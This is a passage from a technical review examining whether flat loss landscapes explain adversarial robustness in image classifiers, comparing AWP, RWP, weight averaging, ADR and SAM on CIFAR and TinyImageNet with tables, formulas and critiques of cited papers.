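One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a network could learn its task if training kept moving its weights in the worst direction. Wu and colleagues offer no proof of convergence and leave guarantees for the maximization to later work. Their PAC-Bayes argument concerns the error of the trained weights, not whether training can find them. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) explains that training against weight perturbations is harder than ordinary adversarial training because the minimization and the maximization both act on the weights, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the maximization acts only on the inputs.

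According to the meta-review, everyone agreed to accept the paper after the authors' response. One reviewer still found the theoretical justification hard to verify from that response alone.

In practice, the answer depends on γ. Both plain adversarial training and TRADES improved notably with AWP at sizes from 0.001 to 0.005. At γ = 0.02, the landscape was flattest and the robust generalization gap smallest, but robustness fell on both training and test images. The reviewer's concern was justified for large perturbations. The result also shows that making the landscape as flat as possible isn't the right goal.

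*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also found that small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it significantly. The paper's explanation is that the network has to use some of its capacity to withstand weight perturbations, which leaves less for withstanding attacks on the images.

If γ is too small, robust overfitting returns. Stutz and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.0005 to 0.02 with one to seven ascent steps, and found one step at 0.01 worked best. The table shows three of these values on their ResNet-18, with robust test error measured by AutoAttack.

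| γ | Robust test error, last (%) | Robust test error, early stopping (%) | Average-case sharpness, last | Worst-case sharpness, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| 0.001 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
| 0.005 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| 0.01 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |

At γ = 0.001, the error was 4.1 points higher at the end of training than with early stopping, and the adversarial test loss had doubled from 1.35 to about 2.7. At γ = 0.01, the error was only 0.7 points higher and the loss hardly changed. With AWP, researchers can therefore avoid having to decide when to stop training, but they have to choose a suitable γ instead.

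With the smallest perturbation, γ = 0.001, the final network was unexpectedly sharper than the plain one by both measures, with twice the worst-case sharpness, but its error was 4 points lower. The higher worst-case sharpness may be partly due to measuring it over perturbations up to a relative size of 0.003, three times as far as AWP moved the weights. Training could have flattened the loss close to the weights and left it steep further out. The difference in average-case sharpness is only slightly larger than measurement noise. Still, the lower error can't be credited to flatness as these measures define it.

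With early stopping, AWP's advantage was also smaller here than in the original experiments. It was at most 1.3 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test images. Stutz and colleagues got an early-stopped error of 53.0% both with weight averaging and with TRADES at its strongest setting, slightly lower than AWP's best.

### Random weight perturbation as a causal test

If a flat landscape were enough to make a network robust, it shouldn't matter how training made it flat. Random weight perturbation can test this because it replaces AWP's loss-increasing direction with a random one and keeps the rest of the training procedure the same.

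Wu and colleagues found that random perturbations up to 0.3 times the size of the weights barely changed test robustness, while those from 0.6 upward lowered it. The smaller perturbations also left the landscape about as sharp as before. This fits the flatness explanation but does little to support it, because a perturbation that hardly changes the loss is unlikely to change the trained network much. Perturbations as large as the weights made the landscape about as flat as AWP did at γ = 0.005, but robust accuracy on the training images collapsed.

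The experiment rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, because networks whose loss landscapes looked equally flat differed greatly in test robustness. But it doesn't show that flatness has no benefit, since the large perturbations also changed how well the networks fit the training data. Suppose, hypothetically, that random perturbation lowered a network's robust accuracy from 84% to 42% on training data and from 43% to 38% on test data. Flatness might then have reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 41 points to 4, even though the network became less robust on test images.

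The failure of random perturbation also does not prove that AWP works through flatness. If both methods can produce the same flatness, something else must explain the difference in their results, and the obvious candidate is how well the network fits the training data. AWP flattens the landscape with a perturbation about 200 times smaller than random perturbation does, so the network can still learn the training images.

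One landscape may also have been steeper than the other in some directions. Wu and colleagues compared the two by eye in plots along random directions, which random perturbation trains against and which miss the steepest directions. The test therefore can't rule out that AWP succeeds because it reduces worst-case sharpness.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) injects Gaussian noise into the weights and uses a Taylor expansion to smooth the updates. The paper reports a flatter landscape and improvements in both robustness and clean accuracy. Random noise can apparently help if training uses it differently, so Wu and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to every form of random perturbation.

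### AWP at equal training fit

A better test would compare networks that fit the training data equally well. Stutz and colleagues didn't plan this comparison, but several of their ResNet-18 networks finished with a robust training error between 30% and 33%. The table compares seven of them at the end of training. The cyclic learning rate in the table repeatedly rises and falls, and the weaker attacks stop as soon as the predicted label changes.

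| Method | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Average-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, γ = 0.005 | 31.8 | 55.0 | 0.54 |
| Cyclic learning rate, three cycles | 30.6 | 55.2 | 0.53 |
| Label noise | 30.0 | 56.2 | 0.33 |
| Strong weight decay | 32.8 | 58.1 | 0.51 |
| Self-supervision | 31.6 | 58.1 | 0.46 |
| Batch size 8 | 31.4 | 58.2 | 1.55 |
| Weaker training attacks | 30.0 | 65.7 | 1.28 |

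AWP has the lowest test error, but average-case sharpness doesn't explain why. Strong weight decay gave almost the same sharpness and training error as AWP, yet its test error was 3.1 percentage points higher. Training with a batch size of 8 gave the same test error as weight decay, but the network was three times as sharp. The two sharpest networks have the highest test errors, but one of them was trained against weaker attacks, which would make it less robust however flat its landscape was. The difference between AWP and weight decay is 31 of the 1,000 test images, so the order of the first five networks is uncertain.

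Stutz and colleagues' measurements of two WideResNets from RobustBench give AWP more support. One is the released TRADES network. The other has a clean accuracy of 85.36%, the same figure that Wu and colleagues report for TRADES with AWP.

| Released network | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
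| TRADES | 33.6 | 46.4 | 12.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| TRADES with AWP | 16.5 | 43.9 | 27.4 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The AWP network is flatter by both measures and more robust on test images. It also fits the training data much more closely, so a looser fit can't explain its advantage. The difference is only 2.5 points on the smaller test sample, but it is a similar 3.1 points in the AutoAttack results above. The most likely explanation is that AWP delayed robust overfitting, so the network could learn from the training images for longer before its test robustness declined.

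This supports Wu and colleagues' view that flatness is useful when training robustness is high. But it contradicts their claim that a flatter landscape leads to a smaller gap, since the flatter network's gap is more than twice as large. Different groups trained the two networks, so other settings may have contributed to the difference.

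## Other training methods that flatten the adversarial loss

AWP perturbs the weights to raise the average loss on a whole batch. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* argues that this perturbs the weights more than is needed to prevent robust overfitting, and that the excess reduces robustness. The paper's method, Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP), computes the perturbation only on examples that the network already fits fairly well.

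### Perturbing the weights for low-loss examples only

The argument for RWP is based on an experiment with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers sorted the adversarial examples by their loss and applied AWP to one range of losses at a time. Perturbing the weights against low-loss examples was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while perturbing them against high-loss examples didn't prevent it and made the network less robust.

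In ordinary AWP, the direction of the weight perturbation depends most on high-loss examples, the ones the network hasn't yet learned. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p, so an example with p = 0.1 has a gradient nine times as large as one with p = 0.9.

RWP leaves them out by setting a loss threshold c. Its perturbation v follows the gradient

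$$\nabla_v\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i)\le c\big]\;\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 for examples at or below the threshold and 0 for the rest. After each ascent step, RWP rescales v to γ times the size of the weights and checks the losses again. It stops after ten steps, or earlier if no example is left below the threshold. The weight update then uses every example in the batch, as in AWP.

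Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.9, 1.8 and 3.0, and the threshold is 1.7. The first ascent step uses only the two examples below the threshold. If it raises their losses to 1.1 and 1.9, the next step uses only the example at 1.1. Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so RWP barely differs from plain adversarial training.

The best threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18 for the correct class, so the "low-loss" examples include some that the network misclassifies. The researchers used 4.0 on CIFAR-100. Both thresholds are a little below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred.

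The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNets, in percent. RST is the method that adds 500,000 unlabeled images.

| Base method | Attack | No weight perturbation | AWP | RWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | PGD-20 | 55.47 | 58.57 | 62.87 |
| Plain adversarial training | AutoAttack | 52.18 | 53.63 | 54.61 |
| TRADES | PGD-20 | 56.05 | 59.20 | 60.45 |
| TRADES | AutoAttack | 52.64 | 55.32 | 57.20 |
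| RST | PGD-20 | 62.40 | 63.67 | 64.11 |
| RST | AutoAttack | 59.71 | 59.80 | 60.36 |

With plain adversarial training, RWP's accuracy is 4.3 points higher than AWP's against PGD-20 but only 1.0 point higher against AutoAttack. The RWP network's accuracy is 8.3 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD-20, compared with 3.3 points for the network without weight perturbation. Much of RWP's apparent gain therefore comes from PGD being less effective against this network. With TRADES, RWP's lead over AWP against AutoAttack is larger, at 1.9 points. RWP's accuracy on clean images is also 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than AWP's.

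The comparison with AWP is fairly well controlled. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also varied the threshold while keeping the other settings fixed. A threshold of zero gives plain adversarial training and an infinite one gives AWP, and a wide range of values in between did better than either. However, RWP can be slower, because an update with ten ascent steps can take 21 forward and backward passes, compared with 12 for AWP's default.

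The paper doesn't measure or plot sharpness. It argues that robustness to weight perturbations and robustness to attacks don't help each other, and that AWP works mainly by suppressing overfitting. RWP doesn't account for how much the loss rises on part of the batch, so it probably flattens the overall landscape less than AWP does at the same γ. If so, flatness would not easily explain RWP's higher robustness.

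### Robust overfitting and low-loss examples

The same group looked for the cause of robust overfitting in these examples. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks at attack bounds from 0 to 10/255 and found robust overfitting only at the larger ones. Most training examples had a low loss under weak attacks, while strong attacks produced a mixture of low and high losses. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that robust overfitting is much weaker at 2/255 than at larger bounds.

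Either the high-loss or the low-loss examples could be responsible for robust overfitting, so Yu and colleagues tried removing each group from training. Robust overfitting remained when they removed high-loss examples from epoch 100 onward, but disappeared when they removed low-loss examples from the start of training. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become low only after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100.

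Yu and colleagues argue that the attacks on these examples have become too weak for the network, so training on them is no longer useful. A simpler explanation is that removing them stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. This would support the view that training fit explains the robust generalization gap. But a close fit can't be sufficient, because networks trained against weak attacks also fit most of their examples closely and don't overfit in this way.

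Researchers still disagree about the cause. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and colleagues (2022) blamed high-loss examples, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. "Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training" lists explanations based on individual losses and noisy labels, then adds one based on the features the network learns for different classes.

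Removing examples wastes data, so Yu and colleagues tried keeping the low-loss examples and raising their loss to at least about 1.5 on CIFAR-10. One version perturbs the weights against these examples, much as RWP does. The other multiplies their loss instead. An example with a loss of 0.3 gets a multiplier of 5, which also makes its gradient five times larger. Yu and colleagues compare this to training on the example with a learning rate too high for the network to fit it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

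| Training | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Loss multiplied | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Weights perturbed | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Multiplying the loss seems to have eliminated robust overfitting and made the network more robust to PGD-20, but the network is 20 points worse against AutoAttack than the plain one at its best checkpoint. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of scaled losses, which leave a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its output scores. They included this version only to test their explanation of robust overfitting. It's weak evidence even for that, because a network with 28% robust accuracy has less accuracy to lose through overfitting.

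Perturbing the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 8.2 at the last. No other version produced a real gain, which is some evidence that weight perturbation itself helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because multiplying the loss failed for a separate reason.

Flooding is a simpler way to stop the training loss from getting too low. It replaces the batch loss L with

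$$|L-b|+b$$

for a chosen level b. At b = 0.5, a batch loss of 0.3 becomes 0.7 and the gradient changes sign, so the next update raises the loss instead of lowering it. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, added flooding to a method that trains on one-step attacks. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.3% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point.

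Li and Yu justify flooding by the belief that flat minima generalize better, but flooding directly controls how low the training loss can go. If limiting training fit improves robustness, that would explain the 1.5-point gain whether or not the landscape became flatter.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging doesn't interfere with training at all. It keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly toward the current ones after each update:

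$$\bar w\ \leftarrow\ \tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

People then use the averaged copy as the final network. A common choice is τ = 0.995, which *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* takes from earlier work, including that of Gowal and colleagues (2020). With this value, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. That is roughly the last epoch of training for 50,000 images in batches of 128, where an epoch has 391 updates. Chen and colleagues (2021) had also used weight averaging against robust overfitting, together with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs.

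Weight averaging can help without finding a flatter point, although that is the usual explanation for its benefit. Suppose one weight keeps jumping between 0.9 and 1.1 in a valley with its minimum at 1.0 and a constant curvature of 100. At both points the loss is 0.5 above the minimum. The averaged weight stays very close to 1.0, which removes nearly all of that excess. But it is in no flatter a place, because a random step of 0.05 to the left or right raises the loss by 0.125 on average, whether it starts at 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. Averaging would reach a flatter point only if the curvature varied, for example in a valley with one steep side and one gentle one.

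Averaging gives consistent gains. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in percent, as reported in "Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training". TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and dataset | Plain | Averaged | Averaged, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.81 | 49.93 | 50.72 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.95 | 26.27 | 27.36 |
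| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 18.06 | 19.30 | 19.58 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.12 | 53.97 | 55.01 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.45 | 30.22 | 30.73 |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 20.76 | 22.77 | 23.22 |

These results use early stopping, so the improvement of 1.1 to 2.0 points comes on top of early stopping. AWP adds only 0.3 to 1.1 points once the weights are averaged, so AWP and weight averaging may provide some of the same benefit.

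That benefit doesn't seem to be lower sharpness. Stutz and colleagues measured an average-case sharpness of 1.28 for their network with weight averaging, against 1.21 for plain adversarial training. The difference is within measurement noise, but averaging clearly didn't flatten the network as AWP did. This may be partly because the learning rate is very low late in training, so the weights barely move and their average is almost the same as the current weights.

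This evidence is mismatched because the sharpness values describe the networks at the end of training, while the robustness gains come from early stopping. Averaging might have produced a flatter network at the earlier checkpoint, when the learning rate was higher.

### Softened labels from an averaged teacher

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) uses the averaged network as a teacher. The standard training label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class, even when an attack has made the image look like something else. ADR mixes this label y with the teacher's predicted probabilities P:

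$$y'=\lambda_i P+(1-\lambda_i)\,y,\qquad \lambda_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda-(P_{\max}-P_y)\big)$$

Here P_max is the teacher's highest probability and P_y is its probability for the correct class. When the teacher is wrong, the second formula reduces the teacher's influence so that the correct class still gets the highest probability.

Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, the teacher assigns probability 0.5 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.2 to the remaining classes together. If λ is 0.9, then λᵢ is 0.7, and the new label gives 0.51 to dog, 0.35 to cat and 0.14 to the rest. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training, so the labels depend more on the teacher as it improves. ADR also uses a temperature setting to make the teacher's predictions more even, and lowers the temperature over time. Both the attack and the weight update use the new labels.

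With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ADR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last. Accuracy still fell by 3.2 points between the two checkpoints, so ADR reduced robust overfitting but didn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, ADR raised accuracy by 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 4.6 at the last.

Much of ADR's benefit overlaps with that of weight averaging and AWP. Adding ADR to a ResNet-18 that already used both gained 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on TinyImageNet. With a WideResNet, the gains were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1.

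The only evidence that ADR flattens the loss is a landscape plot, in which its curve is flatter than plain adversarial training's but also higher. The researchers recomputed the adversarial examples at each step, but the paper gives no sharpness value.

Softer labels alone would tend to produce such a curve. With two classes and a target probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the correct class's score is ln 9, or about 2.2, above the other. With a target of 1, training keeps pushing the scores apart. If they reach a difference of 8, changing the final layer's weights by 10% changes that difference by 0.8, compared with 0.22 for the softer label. The network with softer labels therefore looks flatter on images it gets wrong, even if it misclassifies as many. Label smoothing had a similar effect in Stutz and colleagues' experiments. ADR does improve robustness, but the plot can't show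 that flatness is the cause.

### Weight perturbation in recent work

Researchers have also used weight perturbation to try to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly drops to about zero robust accuracy against PGD while its accuracy against the one-step attack keeps rising. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces this failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in individual layers and proposes a weight-perturbation method called LAP to prevent it. LAP is meant to stop the network from exploiting a weak attack, so its success wouldn't show that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness under strong attacks.

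Work on pretrained networks has concentrated on other choices. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained networks, including vision transformers, across six datasets, varying the network, the loss and how much of the network to fine-tune. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, especially in large models, and convolutional networks often did better than transformers. The benchmark doesn't vary weight perturbation, averaging or sharpness penalties, so it provides no evidence that the gains from AWP on small networks trained from scratch carry over to fine-tuning.

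### Do the leading models use these methods?

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard suggests that data has mattered more than weight perturbation. In April 2026, each of its top ten entries used networks trained with 20 million to 300 million synthetic images. The top entry had 73.71% robust accuracy. The two AWP entries from 2020 ranked 33rd and 56th, with 60.04% and 56.17%.

Progress has been much slower among models trained without additional images. The best has 58.09%, only 1.9 points above the lower-ranked AWP entry, which also used no additional images. AWP is therefore still close to the best results on the original training set, though far behind the overall leader.

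The leaderboard's notes don't establish whether the leaders use AWP or weight averaging, but they identify a few lower-ranked models that do. Two CIFAR-10 entries from the same paper have the same architecture and additional training data. The one marked as using weight averaging has 62.54% robust accuracy, against 61.56% for the other. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, learnable boundary guided adversarial training has 31.20% robust accuracy when combined with AWP. Its best entry with the same architecture but no mention of AWP has 29.33%, even though it was tested against a slightly weaker attack. Other settings may also differ within these pairs, but the gains of one to two points agree with the controlled experiments.

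Extra data appears to reduce the benefit of AWP. In the RWP experiments, AWP improved AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points with plain adversarial training and 2.7 with TRADES, but by only 0.1 with RST, which adds 500,000 unlabeled images. Wu and colleagues also saw their smallest gain with RST, probably because the extra images already limit robust overfitting.

One result with a million synthetic images is more favourable. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 that combined ADR, AWP and weight averaging reached 29.59%, while two other methods that also used synthetic images reached 28.50% and 28.88% with networks of similar size. This isn't a matched comparison, because the three methods differ in more than flattening.

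The leading models use at least 20 times as many synthetic images. Wang and colleagues found no robust overfitting with datasets of this kind, so AWP would lose its largest benefit, which is preventing the drop in accuracy late in training. AWP could still improve the best checkpoint, but RobustBench has no pair of models at that scale marked as trained with and without it.

### Gains with and without measured flattening

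Several of these methods have results for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet of the same size, and their baselines differ by at most 0.1 points. The table lists each method's gain in AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint alongside the evidence that it flattens the landscape.

| Method | Baseline (%) | Gain (points) | Evidence of flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 52.18 | 1.5 | Measured: average-case sharpness fell from 1.21 to 0.35 |
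| RWP | 52.18 | 2.4 | None |
| Weight averaging | 52.12 | 1.9 | Measured: no flattening, 1.28 against 1.21 |
| ADR | 52.12 | 1.1 | Plot only |

AWP has the clearest evidence of flattening, but weight averaging gained 0.4 points more without any measured flattening. That difference is weak evidence because it comes from separate papers, which may have chosen their best checkpoints differently. The sharpness values also come from a smaller model, Stutz and colleagues' ResNet-18, at the end of training. Even so, a gain of one or two points over early stopping evidently doesn't require a large fall in average-case sharpness.

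The evidence for flatness is better when training runs to the end. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, AWP greatly reduced both sharpness and robust overfitting, the decline in robustness late in training. But removing low-loss examples also eliminated robust overfitting without any attempt to flatten the landscape, and both methods keep a network from fitting its training data as closely.

Comparing the sharpness of networks trained with AWP and RWP at the same γ would be a direct test. If the RWP network were sharper but still more robust, AWP's success would be better explained by preventing a close fit to low-loss examples than by flatness. If the RWP network were flatter, its advantage would support the flatness hypothesis.

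## Flatness of the ordinary loss and robustness to attack

The claim examined so far is that a flat adversarial loss helps robustness carry over from training images to new ones. A separate claim is that a flat ordinary loss makes a network robust even if it has never trained on an attacked image. People often confuse the two. For example, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) cites Wu and colleagues as evidence that sharpness-aware training can improve robustness without adversarial examples, but Wu and colleagues' method, AWP, is an addition to adversarial training.

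Stutz and colleagues wrote that flatness of the clean loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness", and found that it correlated only weakly with adversarial test loss. But they studied adversarial training, so their results don't show how flatness affects robustness without it.

### SAM on clean images

SAM offers a direct test because it optimizes for flat regions of the ordinary loss without training on adversarial images. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with SAM and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then attacked both networks with PGD-10. SAM with a perturbation radius of 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1% at an attack bound of 1/255, and from 8.9% to 15.6% at 2/255. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 94.7% with SAM and 94.6%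 with SGD.

The bounds of 1/255 and 2/255 are an eighth and a quarter of the standard 8/255. SAM's robust accuracy fell by 40 points between them, so at 8/255 it would probably be close to zero. A network adversarially trained at 8/255 still had 78.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, though its clean accuracy was only 84.2%.

PGD-10 is a fairly weak test. The same research group repeated the comparison with AutoAttack in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. Both attacks are bounded by 32/255 in the L2 norm, a quarter of the bound in the AWP experiments.

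| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, clean images | 93.9 | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| SGD, clean images | 94.5 | 41.5 | 31.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 58.6 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial training, L2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

At a radius of 0.4, SAM's accuracy was 17 points higher than SGD's against PGD-10 and 20 points higher against AutoAttack, so the improvement isn't a result of misleading gradients. SAM also raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.5% to 10.3% on TinyImageNet. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, the gain was 11.9 points for a ResNet-18, but only 2.9 for a vision transformer and 2.4 for a WideResNet.

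However, the choice between two ordinary optimizers matters almost as much. SGD is 18 points more robust than Adam against AutoAttack, although neither is designed to find flat regions. Wei and colleagues also report no sharpness values, so their results show that SAM improves robustness, but not that it does so by flattening the loss.

Both papers recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. SAM does need less computation, since it roughly doubles that of ordinary training, while adversarial training with PGD-10 multiplies it by about ten. The accuracy argument is weaker, because adversarial training can use a small bound. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training at an L2 bound of 16/255 kept 94.5% clean accuracy, within 0.2 points of SAM. Its robust accuracy was 82.2% at 1/255 and 61.7% at 2/255, compared with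 56.1% and 15.6% for SAM. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy with the same training bound was 74.8%, compared with 78.7% for SAM.

### A toy model of why SAM helps

Wei and colleagues explain SAM's benefit with a linear classifier that sees one robust feature and d weak ones. The robust feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, and a small attack can't change its sign. Each weak feature has a mean of only η times the label and a variance of 1, so an attack of size ε can reduce that mean to η − ε. If every weak feature has weight 1, the best weight for the robust feature in ordinary training is

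$$w^*=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2\eta}$$

Adversarial training replaces η with η − ε. When the attack is half as large as η, the weight on the robust feature doubles.

For SAM with a weight perturbation of up to ε, Wei and colleagues derive a weight of about w\*(1 + 2ε²/3). But their proof loses the variance of the sum of the weak features, which is d, from an exponent. Restoring it gives

$$w_{\mathrm{SAM}}\approx w^*\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3d}\Big)$$

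With 100 weak features and a perturbation of 0.5, SAM increases the weight by less than 0.1%. The published formula, which Zhang and colleagues repeat, gives 17%. SAM still moves the classifier in the right direction, but the effect is much too small to account for a 20-point gain.

### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

Both papers also appeal to a more general link between inputs and weights. A layer that computes Wx responds to an input change δ with

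$$W(x+\delta)=Wx+W\delta$$

A change V to the weights can produce exactly the same output. It only has to satisfy Vx = Wδ, and one solution is

$$V=\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W+V)\,x=W(x+\delta)$$

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². Relative to W, this V is never larger than δ is relative to x.

For example, weights W = (2, 1) and input x = (3, 4) give an output of 10. Lowering the first input by 1 reduces the output to 8. Changing the weights to (1.76, 0.68) and leaving the input at (3, 4) also gives 8.

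If the loss barely changes for any V of that size, it also barely changes under the attack. For a single image and a fully connected first layer, this holds however deep the network is, because the later layers receive the same values in both cases.

It does not hold for a set of images, because each image needs its own V. Suppose a classifier computes wx − 2 with w = 1 and assigns class A to negative scores and class B to positive ones. An image with x = 1 belongs to A and one with x = 3 belongs to B. An attacker who can change x by 0.5 can move both images closer to the boundary, to 1.5 and 2.5. Changing the weight instead would produce the same scores only if w rose to 1.5 for the first image and fell to 0.83 for the second. Any single change to w raises the loss on one image and lowers it on the other, so the average loss can be fairly flat even though an attacker can raise the loss on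 both. SAM and the usual sharpness measures change the weights in the same way for every image in a batch.

Convolutional layers add another restriction. They apply the same small set of weights at every position, but an attack changes each position differently, so usually no change to those weights reproduces the attack's effect exactly.

In deeper layers, the main problem is the size of the change. A later layer receives features φ(x) from the layers before it, and an attack δ on the input changes them by φ(x + δ) − φ(x). If each of 17 earlier layers can double the length of a change, a small δ can grow by a factor of up to 131,072. The equivalent change to the later layer's weights may then lie far outside the region where anyone has shown the loss to be flat.

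### Flat regions with confident errors

Walter and colleagues study this link in the last layer, where a matrix W turns the features φ into class scores. They use relative flatness, a measure from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) that multiplies the trace of the Hessian by the squared size of the weights to deal with the rescaling objection. Because higher values mean a sharper loss, they call it relative sharpness. For one image with predicted class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

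$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The sum measures uncertainty. It is 0.5 if two classes each have probability 0.5, and about 0.02 if one of ten classes has probability 0.99. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a network that assigns probability 0.99 to the wrong class gets the same low value as one that assigns 0.99 to the right class, if their weights and features are the same size.

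Attacks on real networks end in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues call these regions the "Uncanny Valley". They tracked relative sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 on a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Sharpness peaked at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, then dropped to nearly zero while the loss stayed high. Four earlier layers showed the same pattern on a WideResNet.

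Another of their experiments flattened the loss without making the network more robust. They multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, which made the network much more confident without changing any predicted class, so its loss on clean images became extremely flat. Accuracy against PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 93%, but only because the flat loss left PGD without a useful gradient. All the adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled the rescaled one.

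A flat ordinary loss is therefore not enough for robustness, at least when flatness is measured as relative flatness. The rescaling objection doesn't apply here, because multiplying the last layer's weights changes the network's confidence and hence its loss.

Walter and colleagues also compared an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network kept its loss stable over a radius about 20 times as large, but the trace of its Hessian was slightly higher (1.0 compared with 0.6), which they attribute to its lower confidence. Ranking the two networks by the flatness of the ordinary loss would therefore have wrongly identified the ordinarily trained one as more robust.

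### The claimed certificate

Despite these results, Walter and colleagues argue that flatness guarantees robustness to small changes in each image. Such a guarantee gives a radius within which no change to the image can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount.

Their argument applies the input–weight link to the last layer. Suppose the earlier layers can stretch any change by at most a factor L, and the features always have length at least r. An input change of length t then alters the features by at most a fraction Lt/r of their length, which is equivalent to a change of the same relative size in W. Expanding the loss ℓ around the current weights gives

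$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \frac{Lt}{r}\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W\ell\|\;+\;\frac{L^2t^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa\;+\;\frac{t^3\,k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}$$

for k classes and m features. Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and drop the first term. Only the curvature term and the cubic term remain. Setting their sum equal to the tolerated rise in loss and solving for t gives the certified radius, which grows as κ falls.

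Even if this were correct, flatness could increase the certified radius only up to a limit, because the cubic term doesn't depend on κ. With ten classes, 512 features, L = 10, r = 1 and a tolerated rise of 2.3, a perfectly flat network would have a certified radius of about 0.002. The proof assumes that images have length at most 1. On that scale, an attack of 8/255 on every colour value has length 0.031, about 14 times the certified radius. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

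### Opazo's counterexample

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the certificate is invalid. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual images add up to zero, but each one can be far from zero. An attack on one image depends on that image's own gradient, so the proof can't drop the first-order term.

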